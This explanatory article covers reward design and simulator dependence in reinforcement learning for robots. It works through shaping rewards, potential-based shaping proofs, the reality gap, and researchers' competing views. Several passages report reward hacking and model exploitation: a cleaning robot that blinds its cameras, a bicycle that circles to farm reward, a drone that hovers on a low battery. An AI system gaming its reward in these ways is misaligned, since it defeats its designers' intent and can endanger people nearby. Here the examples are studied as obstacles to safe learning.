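# Reward shaping and simulator dependence as obstacles to safe reinforcement learning for robots

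## How a robot learns from reward, and why it needs a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. The system tries an action, a formula turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to increase the total reward on later tries. Supervised learning, the more familiar kind, instead uses examples labelled with the correct answer. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in board games and video games, where a program can play as many times as needed. For physical machines, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) cites champion-level drone racing and the walking controllers of commercial four-legged robots.

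### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a wheeled robot in a restaurant has to carry a tray of glasses from the kitchen door to a table without touching anyone.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next: the robot's position and speed, the tilt of the tray, and where the people are and which way they are walking. An *action* is a command to the motors. For this robot, it could be a forward speed and a turning rate, issued ten times a second, so each *step* lasts a tenth of a second. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. In current work it is usually a neural network, and it often gives a probability for each possible action instead of a single choice. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. Here it starts at the kitchen door and ends when the tray reaches the table, the robot touches somebody, or 60 seconds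 (600 steps) run out.

After every step the *reward function* gives the robot a number. The sum of these numbers over an episode is the *return*, and training tries to make the return as large as possible. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number slightly below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the only reward is 1 point for delivering the tray, and a delivery takes 300 steps. At the kitchen door, that point is worth about 0.05 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.74 with γ = 0.999. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that still count. It is 100 steps (ten seconds of driving) for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999, so a designer who picks 0.99 for this robot makes a delivery to the far side of the room almost worthless. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets discounting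 as if every step carried a chance of 1−γ that all reward stops for good.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the *Markov decision process*. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write it as a list of five things:

M = (S, A, p, R, γ)

S is the set of possible states and A is the set of possible actions. The term p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′. R is the reward function and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The designer must therefore include enough information in the state for this to hold, and it is easy to leave something out. For example, a single camera image shows where a waiter is standing but not whether the waiter is about to step into the robot's path, so two identical images can be followed by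 different events. Designers address this by adding speeds, a few past images, or some form of memory.

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. There may be several optimal policies, all with the same expected return. Optimality is relative to R, so a policy can be optimal for a badly written reward. It also depends only on the average return. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for a delivery and loses 10 for touching a person, and ignore discounting. A fast policy that delivers 99 trays in 100 and hits somebody on the remaining trip averages 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. A cautious policy that never touches anyone, but runs out of time on 15 trips in 100, averages 0.85, so training favours the fast policy of the two.

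### The training loop

The policy starts as a neural network with more or less random settings, so the robot's movements look random too. Training then proceeds in a loop.

The robot follows its current policy with some randomness, because if it always repeated the best action it had found, it would never discover a better one. Too much randomness wastes attempts, and how to balance trying new actions with using those that already work is a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning.

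At each step, the computer records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A full 60-second episode of the tray robot produces 600 of these records.

The algorithm uses these records to estimate *value*, which is the return the robot can expect from a given state onward. A move that brings no immediate penalty can still lead to a state of low value, as when the robot squeezes between two chairs and reaches a dead end. Most algorithms use the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows. Suppose the current estimate for a spot in the middle of the room is 0.50. The robot turns left there, receives no reward, and reaches the entrance to a clear aisle that the algorithm values at 0.60. With γ = 0.99, this step gives a value of 0.594 for the first spot, about 0.09 above the old estimate,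 so the algorithm raises that estimate a little. Over many episodes, such corrections carry the effect of a delivery or a collision back to the decisions that led to it. Without them, it would be hard to identify which of several hundred actions was responsible, since a glass may fall at step 400 because of a sharp turn at step 380.

The algorithm then adjusts the policy. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the estimate and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, so the left turn becomes a little more likely. The loop repeats with the new policy, which takes the robot into slightly different situations. Reinforcement learning is therefore harder than fitting a model to a fixed set of data, because every change to the policy also changes the data that come in next. Some algorithms store old records and learn from them repeatedly, which reduces the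 number of fresh attempts needed. Others use each batch once or a few times and then discard it.

### What the designer wants and what the formula measures

The restaurant's owner has a fairly clear idea of success: the tray arrives, the glasses are still standing, and the robot has touched nobody. This is the *task metric*, the measure people would use to judge the finished robot. The reward function, by contrast, is a formula that a computer must be able to evaluate at every step from quantities it can measure.

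The tutorial *Robot Learning* (2025) gives an example reward for a robot that should move quickly in one direction: multiply its position along the track by its speed, then subtract one divided by the height of its body. The product grows as the robot gets further and faster, and the subtracted term becomes large when the robot falls over. The formula is sensible, but it has no term for noise, worn motors or a bystander on the track. More generally, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that any performance measure ranks all possible policies from worst to best, and that two different measures usually produce different rankings. A perfect learning algorithm will find the policy ranked highest by whichever measure it is given.

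One way to keep the two close together is to reward only the outcome. The tray robot gets 1 point when it delivers the tray without contact and 0 at every other step. This *sparse* reward is rarely misleading, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained policy's random commands mostly cancel out, so the robot jitters near the kitchen door until time runs out. Every episode then has a return of zero, and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one episode to another. *Robot Learning* gives the example of folding a T-shirt, where checking whether the shirt is correctly folded is a good test of success but provides too little guidance for learning the task.

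A *dense* reward gives feedback at every step or nearly every step. The designer might add a small bonus for each centimetre gained towards the table, a small penalty for tilting the tray and another for coming within half a metre of a person. Even a clumsy first episode then contains some moves that scored better than others. Extra terms like these are *shaping rewards*, hints that speed up learning but are not part of the task metric. Each hint reflects the designer's opinion about how to do the job, and that opinion can be wrong. If the table stands in a crowd, the half-metre penalty may mean that the robot scores higher by waiting at the kitchen door. Knox and colleagues repeat the advice of the standard textbooks, to specify how to measure outcomes and leave the method to the learner. They also explain that designers often disregard this advice because, when most of what matters about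 a long drive shows only at its end, they are tempted to add a few hints along the way.

### What a simulator computes

A physics simulator is a program that takes a description of the robot and its surroundings (shapes, masses, joints, friction) and computes how they move in small time steps. At each step, it uses the current state and the motor commands to calculate the forces on every object, including gravity and contact between objects. It then calculates how fast each position and speed is changing and uses those rates to compute the state a moment later.

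The equations seldom have an exact solution, so the program approximates one. The simplest method that Gammelli and colleagues describe is the Euler method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the interval and adds the result to the old state. If the tray robot drives at half a metre per second while turning at one radian per second, and the interval is a tenth of a second, the Euler method moves the robot 5 centimetres straight ahead and then turns it. A real robot would follow a curve and end up about 2.5 millimetres to the side of that point. Using ten intervals of a hundredth of a second reduces the error to about a quarter of a millimetre but takes ten times as much arithmetic. Better methods, such as Runge–Kutta, evaluate the rate of change several times within each interval and are much more accurate for the same interval length. Every simulator makes a similar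 trade-off between accuracy and speed.

Rolling across a floor is easier to simulate than a glass sliding on a tray or a wheel catching the leg of a chair. These involve friction and contact, and simple models of them often have significant errors. Simulators may also leave out the delay before a motor responds.

After computing the physics, the simulator generates the readings that the robot's sensors would give, including a camera image if needed. The policy picks an action, the reward function returns a number, and the next interval begins. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a reward term like "distance to the nearest person" is easy to compute. In a real restaurant, someone would have to build a system to measure that distance.

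Early training happens in simulators mainly because an untrained policy can damage a real robot. *Robot Learning* lists the usual consequences of erratic early actions on real hardware: excessive speeds, limbs that strike the robot's own body, and forces beyond what the joints can take. People have to stand by with an emergency stop and reset the scene after each episode. Training on hardware is also slow. Most algorithms need millions of steps, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025). At ten decisions a second, one million steps takes the tray robot about 28 hours of uninterrupted driving, not counting time to clean up broken glass. A simulator avoids physical damage, resets instantly, and can run many copies of the restaurant at once.

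Robots that must avoid people face a further difficulty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) points out that a robot must have some collisions to learn from experience how to avoid them. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about drones, which cannot crash thousands of times in the real world. In a simulator, the tray robot can collide with simulated diners as many times as the algorithm requires.

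### Three meanings of "safe"

Writers on reinforcement learning use the word "safe" for three different properties, and a system can easily have one of them without the others.

A robot is *safe while learning* if it does no unacceptable damage during training, and *safe once deployed* if its finished policy does none in use. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cover both in a definition that much of the field has adopted, which requires respect for safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" leaves open whether a robot must be safe in both phases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) is stricter and requires both. A tray robot that trains entirely in a simulator is safe while learning, but this is no evidence that it will be safe among real guests. Similarly, a robot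 that learns safely at walking pace behind a fence, with an engineer ready to switch it off, may not be safe if its owner later removes the fence.

A shaping reward is called *safe* if it comes with a guarantee that it will not harm learning. Knox and colleagues distinguish this technical meaning from the everyday one, which concerns injury. The most common guarantee is that the best policies are the same with the shaping reward as without it, and a well-known formula called potential-based shaping provides this. But if the original reward has no term for touching people, the best policy may well be to push through them, and a safe shaping reward will only help the robot learn that policy sooner.

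### The two obstacles

A designer has to write a reward whose best policy is the behaviour people want. The sparse reward that most closely specifies this behaviour is often too hard to learn from, and the extra rewards added to guide learning can change what the robot learns to do.

Learning also takes so many attempts, and the early ones are so erratic, that most of them have to happen in a simulator. No simulator copies the world exactly. Because of this difference, called the *reality gap*, a policy that never touches a guest in simulation may still do so in the real world.

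## Three views on how serious the two obstacles are

Researchers disagree about how serious these two obstacles are for using reinforcement learning near people. Some think both are inherent to the method and will remain however good the tools become. Others see them as engineering problems that faster computers and better software are gradually reducing. A third group would avoid most of the trouble by starting from human demonstrations and letting robots improve as they work. Few people hold any of these views without qualification.

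### The case that the obstacles come with the method

A written reward stands in for what people want, and a simulator for the world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues write in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2026) that there are no perfect simulators. The best-known statement of the reward problem comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who in 2016 imagined a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells the example, the robot might close its cameras or create messes to clean them up.

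An inexact stand-in matters more because training searches for high scores instead of trying only ordinary behaviour, and an error can raise a score as easily as lower it. Suppose the tray robot's glasses stay upright in the simulator through even the sharpest turn, one possible policy in a hundred exploits this error, and every policy that does so scores higher than all the others. An algorithm that compares 10 policies at random and keeps the best has about a 10% chance of keeping one that would smash the glasses in a real restaurant. With 100 policies the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. Real algorithms don't pick policies at random, but they do move towards high scores, so a more thorough search can make the result worse.

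*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) stresses that this needs no adversary, since the optimiser can find behaviour that does well in simulation and badly in reality. Researchers call this *model exploitation*, or *reward hacking* when the error lies in the reward. The paper defines both as the existence of two policies that the simulator or reward function ranks in one order and the true measure ranks in the other. By this definition, good short-term predictions are not enough to make a simulator safe to train in. The paper also proves that such pairs are almost unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Skalse and colleagues had proposed the definition for rewards in 2022. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites them for the conclusion that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree, and describes this as a daily problem in practice. One of its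 examples is a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

Pan and colleagues (2022) sorted mistakes in reward design into three types, all of which careful designers make. In a misweighting error, the reward has the right terms in the wrong proportions, as when the tray robot gains more from speed than it loses from a collision. In an ontological error, the designer has the right goal but the reward measures the wrong quantity for it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars rewarded for the average speed of traffic, which could lead them to block the on-ramps. In a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time, as when the tray robot's reward covers the dining room but not the corridor.

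Even a single, obvious safety term in a reward can be hard to weight correctly. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes how a robot learns unsafe behaviour when the collision penalty is too low, and avoids all contact, including the contact its job requires, when the penalty is too high. When the researchers sharply raised the penalty in a simulated button-pressing task, an existing learning method produced policies that never touched the button.

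The safety worry is that the stand-ins are often worst where people are involved. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans usually follow preset movements with simple reactions, and that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about them. If the simulated diners always step aside, the tray robot can learn that driving straight at people clears a path. A larger collision penalty would not fix this, because the robot never collides with anyone in the simulator.

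This reasoning shows that errors exist and that training tends to move towards them, but not how much harm they cause or how hard they are to find and fix.

### The case that engineering wears them down

Jim Fan, who leads a robotics research group at the chipmaker Nvidia, is a prominent advocate of solving the problem with scale. His case rests partly on how fast robots can practice in simulation. According to notes on a 2025 talk (Boels, 2025), a single graphics processor (GPU) can run 10,000 simulated environments at once, and humanoid robots got the equivalent of ten years of walking practice in two hours. Ten years is about 88,000 hours, so each environment would have to run only a little over four times faster than real time. OODA Loop's *New physics sim trains robots 430,000 times faster than reality* quotes Fan giving a higher figure for the simulator Genesis, ten years of experience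 from one hour of computing. If practice is this fast, robots can make the huge number of attempts that reinforcement learning needs for a modest computing bill.

Speed alone would only help a robot learn the simulator's mistakes sooner. Engineers therefore vary friction, weight and even gravity between the copies, a technique called *domain randomisation*. A trick that relies on one value of friction then fails in most of the copies, and training discards it. Yashraj Narang, the head of Nvidia's robotics lab in Seattle, argues in NVIDIA's *Bringing Robots to Life with AI* (2025) that nobody can identify everything about the real world and put it into a simulator, so it makes sense to vary many of its properties at random. Aljalbout and colleagues also argue that an exact copy of the real world is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can transfer successfully if it tolerates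 the differences.

This is a serious reply to the argument about rankings, because a simulator can rank thousands of bad policies in the wrong order without causing harm, as long as the deployed policy works. The reply is weaker when the error is in something nobody thought to vary. Varying the floors and walking speeds across ten thousand simulated restaurants does not help if the diners step aside in all of them, because real diners may not.

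Engineers correct both rewards and simulators through repeated trials. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the usual cycle for rewards, in which a designer writes a reward, trains a robot, watches what it does and edits the reward to remove the unwanted incentive. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, describe the same cycle for simulators. Engineers run a policy on the hardware, find a mismatch with the simulator, correct the simulator and train again, until the policy is reliable. Seo and colleagues care about training time because of this repetition. At 15 minutes per run, an eight-hour day would fit 32 runs if nothing else took any time.

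Seo and colleagues also try to make the reward easier to get right. Rewards for humanoid robots often have more than 20 terms, many of which prescribe how the robot should hold its body or place its feet. Their walking reward has fewer than ten, which leaves fewer weights to tune, and they add a term only if the robot needs it. They also start with weak penalties and increase them as the robot learns to stay up for longer, so that penalties early in training don't stop it from trying to walk. Better learning methods can help as well. *Trajectory First* proposes a method that begins by searching for whole movements that score well, and in the button-pressing task its policies pressed the button despite the excessive penalty.

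Narang expects people to write less and less of this by hand. Nvidia's Eureka, for instance, uses a language model to generate the reward. Narang also argues that reinforcement learning is worth the difficulties because a robot can learn to do things that people can't easily demonstrate. Fitting small parts together by remote control, for example, is very hard, and a robot that learns by trial and error may eventually do it faster than any person could show it.

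Narang does not regard the problem as solved, and says that moving a skill from simulation to reality still takes a lot of thought and engineering. The cycle of watching and editing also works only if somebody sees the fault. People can see within seconds that a humanoid is dragging one foot, but a tray robot that hits a child once in 20,000 deliveries would probably look fine in all 32 runs.

### The case for going around both

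Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, accepts much of the criticism of the standard approach. Imbue's 2023 interview with him, *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley*, has the phrase "simulation is doomed to succeed" in its title. Levine also criticized having a real robot learn from scratch. He said that a robot running a reinforcement learning algorithm in a home would probably wave its arm around and break the window, the dishes and then itself.

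Levine's solution is to give the robot some knowledge of the task before it learns from experience. Levine argued in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that learning from experience takes far too long otherwise. Levine's colleagues Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg describe the method in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. People first operate robots by remote control and record what the robots do. A *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, learns to imitate these recordings. The robot then attempts the task by itself. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns from these marks to predict, at any point in the task, whether the attempt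 is likely to succeed. Training then reinforces the actions that did better than predicted.

With this head start, a robot can learn from a sparse reward. A robot that already succeeds half the time produces plenty of successes and failures to compare, so nobody has to invent hints for it. According to Physical Intelligence, it is fairly easy to get such a model to succeed some of the time but hard to make it succeed reliably, and practice is meant to close that gap. The company has also proposed a method that it says needs only minutes or hours of real practice for the most delicate part of a job, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

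Practising on the real robot also removes the need to foresee everything a simulator should contain. Springenberg's example is a robot that folded cardboard boxes for chocolates. One shipment of cardboard had poor perforations, so the flat sheets stuck together and the robot sometimes pulled out two at once. A programmer writing a simulator would have supplied the sheets one at a time. Hausman grants that simulation works well for walking, and suggests this is because a walking robot mostly needs a good model of its own body, which engineers have to build only once. But handling objects requires a model of everything the robot might touch.

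Levine argues more generally that a system can use a simulator to rehearse and to consider what would happen if it acted differently, but that its knowledge about the world has to come from real experience. Levine also expects models that have learned well from real data to make better use of simulated data.

Safety during this practice depends mainly on the choice of task. Levine says that most parents would let a child try washing dishes alone, but nobody would let a teenager learn to drive without help. A robot can drop a T-shirt, pick it up and learn from the mistake. Hausman says that tasks where failure could be catastrophic may not be the best ones to deploy robots on yet. This is sensible, but it excludes many of the uses where safety matters most. For those, Levine hopes that pretrained models will supply common sense, so that a robot can guess what a "slippery floor" sign means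 without first falling.

A success label is also only a stand-in for what people want. Springenberg recalls a coffee-making robot that pressed the grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. A label that records only whether the robot made the coffee can leave out the excessive force. People had to notice the problem and supply 30 to 50 corrected attempts before the robot became gentler.

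### Should a robot keep learning after deployment?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems should never stop learning. In the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", developers train a policy, freeze it, deploy it, and retrain it when its performance has dropped too far. They consider this a mistake when two conditions hold. First, the best possible policy is out of reach because the world is too complicated for the network or for the available time and computing power. Second, the system still receives a trustworthy reward while it works. Under these conditions there is always a better policy to find, and the reward helps the system find it. They accept that this doesn't apply to every system, such as a draughts program that already plays perfectly and so has nothing left to learn.

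They give four reasons why a frozen policy falls behind. The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when regular diners learn that the tray robot always brakes and start cutting in front of it. The world also changes by itself. Even when an industrial arm keeps repeating the same task, its joints wear and its accuracy drifts. People change their goals, for instance when a regulator issues a new safety rule. Finally, situations come up that training never included, including rare disasters that the system treats as impossible.

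Behdin and colleagues see the reality gap as a direct consequence of freezing policies. They point out that domain randomisation and similar techniques assume engineers can bridge the gap before deployment. A robot that continued learning after deployment could keep correcting for it.

One objection to letting a policy keep changing is that it may no longer be the one engineers tested, whereas they can test a fixed policy thoroughly. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe either, because it degrades as the world changes or needs people to step in. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

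Behdin and colleagues make a good case that frozen policies go stale, but a weaker one that a robot which keeps learning is safer around people. Their evidence is stronger on performance than on physical safety. They give two successful examples. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, but a poor suggestion wastes only a moment of a programmer's time. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. To study physical wear, they use a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, and find that a fixed policy fails while a continual learner keeps up. Their approach also depends on a trustworthy reward, which brings back the problem of writing one. They acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner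 gets plenty of feedback in an instrumented factory and very little in a home, and that a failing sensor can corrupt what the robot learns.

### What divides them

In practice, many researchers combine these approaches. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) train in simulation first and then continue on the real machine. They warn that a careless switch can make the robot lose the skill it learned in simulation. Fan wants to combine internet data, simulation and real robots, according to Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab and Jensen Huang’s Prediction*. Sugi (2026), in *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models*, reports that by 2026 Fan was arguing that robotics would follow the recipe of large language models, which sounds much like Levine's plan. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback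 to Mitigate Reward Hacking* accepts that even well-considered rewards often fail, but suggests that a few targeted corrections may be enough.

The remaining disagreement comes down to six questions.

- Do hints change the goal? If designers can manage with shaping rewards that provably leave the best policy unchanged, they only have to get the original reward right. If they need other kinds of hints, each one is a new opportunity for error.
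- Do designers notice when a reward is wrong? Editing and retraining can only fix the faults that somebody sees. Audits of published reward functions give some idea of how many get through.
- Can software write the reward? A program that proposes rewards needs some way to tell which proposal is best. If a person has to judge, or has to write a formula that judges, part of the original difficulty remains.
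- How accurate does a simulator have to be? Critics worry about any pair of policies that it ranks in the wrong order, while engineers want one policy that survives its errors. The answer may well be different for walking and for handling objects.
- How many real attempts are enough? One supervised robot can provide a few hours of practice. If a task needs far more, a company may have to pool the experience of a whole fleet, and more robots will be making mistakes around people while they learn.
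- What would count as proof of safety? A mathematical guarantee depends on the assumptions behind it, and a clean record covers only the conditions that the robot has met. If the robot keeps learning, its record also belongs partly to policies that it no longer uses.

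## When a hint changes what the robot is trained to do

In the late 1990s, a group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Denmark trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle (Randløv, 1998, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). The program sensed how far the bicycle was leaning, how quickly the lean was changing and where the handlebars pointed. It could turn the handlebars or shift the rider's weight, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, the program needed about 500 falls to learn to balance.

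Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then gave the bicycle the harder task of keeping its balance and reaching a goal a kilometre away. As a hint, they added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half, so circling was a good way to collect reward.

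### Four cells from the goal

A much smaller problem shows the same effect numerically. A robot stands in a corridor, 4 cells from its goal, and can move one cell per step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the robot closer. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

If the robot goes straight to the goal, it collects four bonuses and the 10 points, which arrive with the fourth step:

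1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 10 × 0.99³ ≈ 13.6

If it steps forward, then back, then forward again for ever, it collects a bonus on every other step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

Without the bonus, doing the job would earn a return of 9.7 and the worst possible behaviour would earn 0. The bonus makes that behaviour score almost four times as much as doing the job.

An obvious fix is to subtract 1 point for every step away from the goal. Going straight still returns 13.6, while stepping back and forth now returns only about 0.5. The same fix would probably have worked for the bicycle too. But it is improvised for one kind of loop and doesn't show whether other loopholes remain, a question that a small change to the formula settles.

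### Hints that cancel out

The change comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to every state s. It can be any function of the state, and usually it is higher in states that look more promising. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

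The theorem is that adding F to the reward does not change which policies are optimal, for any potential and any transition probabilities.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along a route. For three steps, with each reward discounted as usual, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For a route of T steps, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) puts it in one line, the new return is

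G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where G is the return under the original reward. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing as the route gets longer. What is left is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy gains the same amount, so the policy with the highest return before the change also has the highest return after it.

In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. It is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. Going straight now earns these shaping rewards:

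| Move | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cells away to 3 | 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 3 cells away to 2 | 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 2 cells away to 1 | 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 cell away to the goal | 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1.00 | 0.97 |

They add up to 4.0. With the 9.7 for arriving, the return is about 13.7. A robot that steps back and forth gets 1.03 for each step forward and loses 0.96 for each step back. Over an endless run this also comes to 4.0, but the robot never gets the reward for arriving. Going straight therefore returns 9.7 more than stepping back and forth, the same difference as without the hint.

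Each trip forward and back earns a little shaping reward, about 0.08 after discounting. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the common claim that loops earn none. But looping earns no more in total than any other route. A robot that never moves collects 0.04 per step in the corridor, which also adds up to 4.0.

The result also applies to policies that are not optimal. Klassen points out that shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal, by the same margin. This is useful in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum. Roboticists still use this construction. For example, *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains a reward model for high-precision manipulation, uses it to add its shaping reward and includes the same telescoping proof.

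The theorem holds for any potential, so it doesn't show which one to choose. Klassen shows why the ideal choice would be the optimal value function, which is the expected return from each state under the best policy. In the corridor, this is 9.70 at 4 cells from the goal, 9.80 at 3, 9.90 at 2 and 10 at 1. With that potential, every step towards the goal has a total reward of exactly 0 and a step in the wrong direction has a total reward of about −0.2, so the robot would only have to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate how many steps were left, and used the negative of that number as the potential. In a second grid,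 where the program had to pick up numbered flags in order, they based the potential on how many flags it had already collected.

### Why other hints have no general guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward can't be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then, according to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the hint is optimal without it. So the potential-based form is the only one guaranteed to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the task. The lecture notes add that other hints may also be safe for a particular environment and original reward.

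In the corridor, a bonus of 0.2 instead of 1 for each step closer is one such hint. Going straight returns 10.5 and the best endless loop returns 10.2, so the bonus does no harm. But this depends on γ, which is not part of the hint. If the designer later raises γ to 0.999, perhaps to give more weight to distant rewards, going straight returns 10.8 and stepping back and forth returns about 100. A potential-based hint would still be harmless after this change, as long as the designer also updated γ in its formula.

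The improvised fix, which subtracted 1 point for each step away, is not quite potential-based either. It equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ. This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the safe form, which in the corridor is a penalty of 0.01 per step for each cell between the robot and its goal. That is too small to matter over 4 cells, but it could matter in a building where the safest route is a long detour, because the robot would be penalized on every step it spends far from the goal.

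Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. To use this extra freedom, a robot designer must know the task well. A hint that is safe in one simulated restaurant may not be safe in another with a different layout, so the designer would have to check again.

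### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof eliminated the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), by assuming that the route never ends, but most robot training uses episodes that do end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one, so the potential it added remains. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends.

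Designers can easily get this wrong. Suppose the designer of the corridor subtracts 20 from the potential everywhere, including at the goal, assuming that a constant makes no difference. The potential is now −24 at the start and −20 at the goal. A robot that never arrives gains 24 from shaping. A robot that goes straight gains only 24 − 0.99⁴ × 20 ≈ 4.8 from shaping, and its total of 14.5 is less than the 24 for never arriving. Setting the goal's potential back to zero restores the original margin, with 33.7 for going straight and 24 for never arriving.

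Time limits cause a similar problem. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that researchers very often cut training into episodes of fixed length, so an episode can stop in a state with any potential. With the original potential in the corridor and a limit of ten steps, a robot that runs out of time 4 cells from the goal keeps about 0.4 points of shaping reward, while one that stops 1 cell away keeps about 3.1. The original reward gives both of them nothing. The paper's method deliberately gives up the guarantee of an identical policy for a stronger effect on learning speed. That may be reasonable for a robot that only has to reach a place, but its designer can no longer cite the theorem to show that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

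The guarantee also concerns the best policy, and a training run may stop long before it finds that. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what a potential does in the meantime. Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora compared two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward and starts with some table Q₀(s, a). The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). After each step, a learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, which for the shaped learner is

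r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the original reward and the maximum is over the next actions a′. For the unshaped learner, the same potentials enter the error through its table instead of its reward, because its entries for s′ are higher by Φ(s′) and its entry for s is higher by Φ(s). The two errors are therefore equal. Both tables change by the same amount, and they always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action available in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. Under the usual rules for choosing actions, the two learners behave identically.

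A potential-based hint is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually overrides it. A bad guess can slow learning considerably. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when the learner has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to first reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The time grows only polynomially if the values are too high and the environment has no randomness, because the learner lowers its estimate of each action that does worse than expected, which makes untried actions look better.

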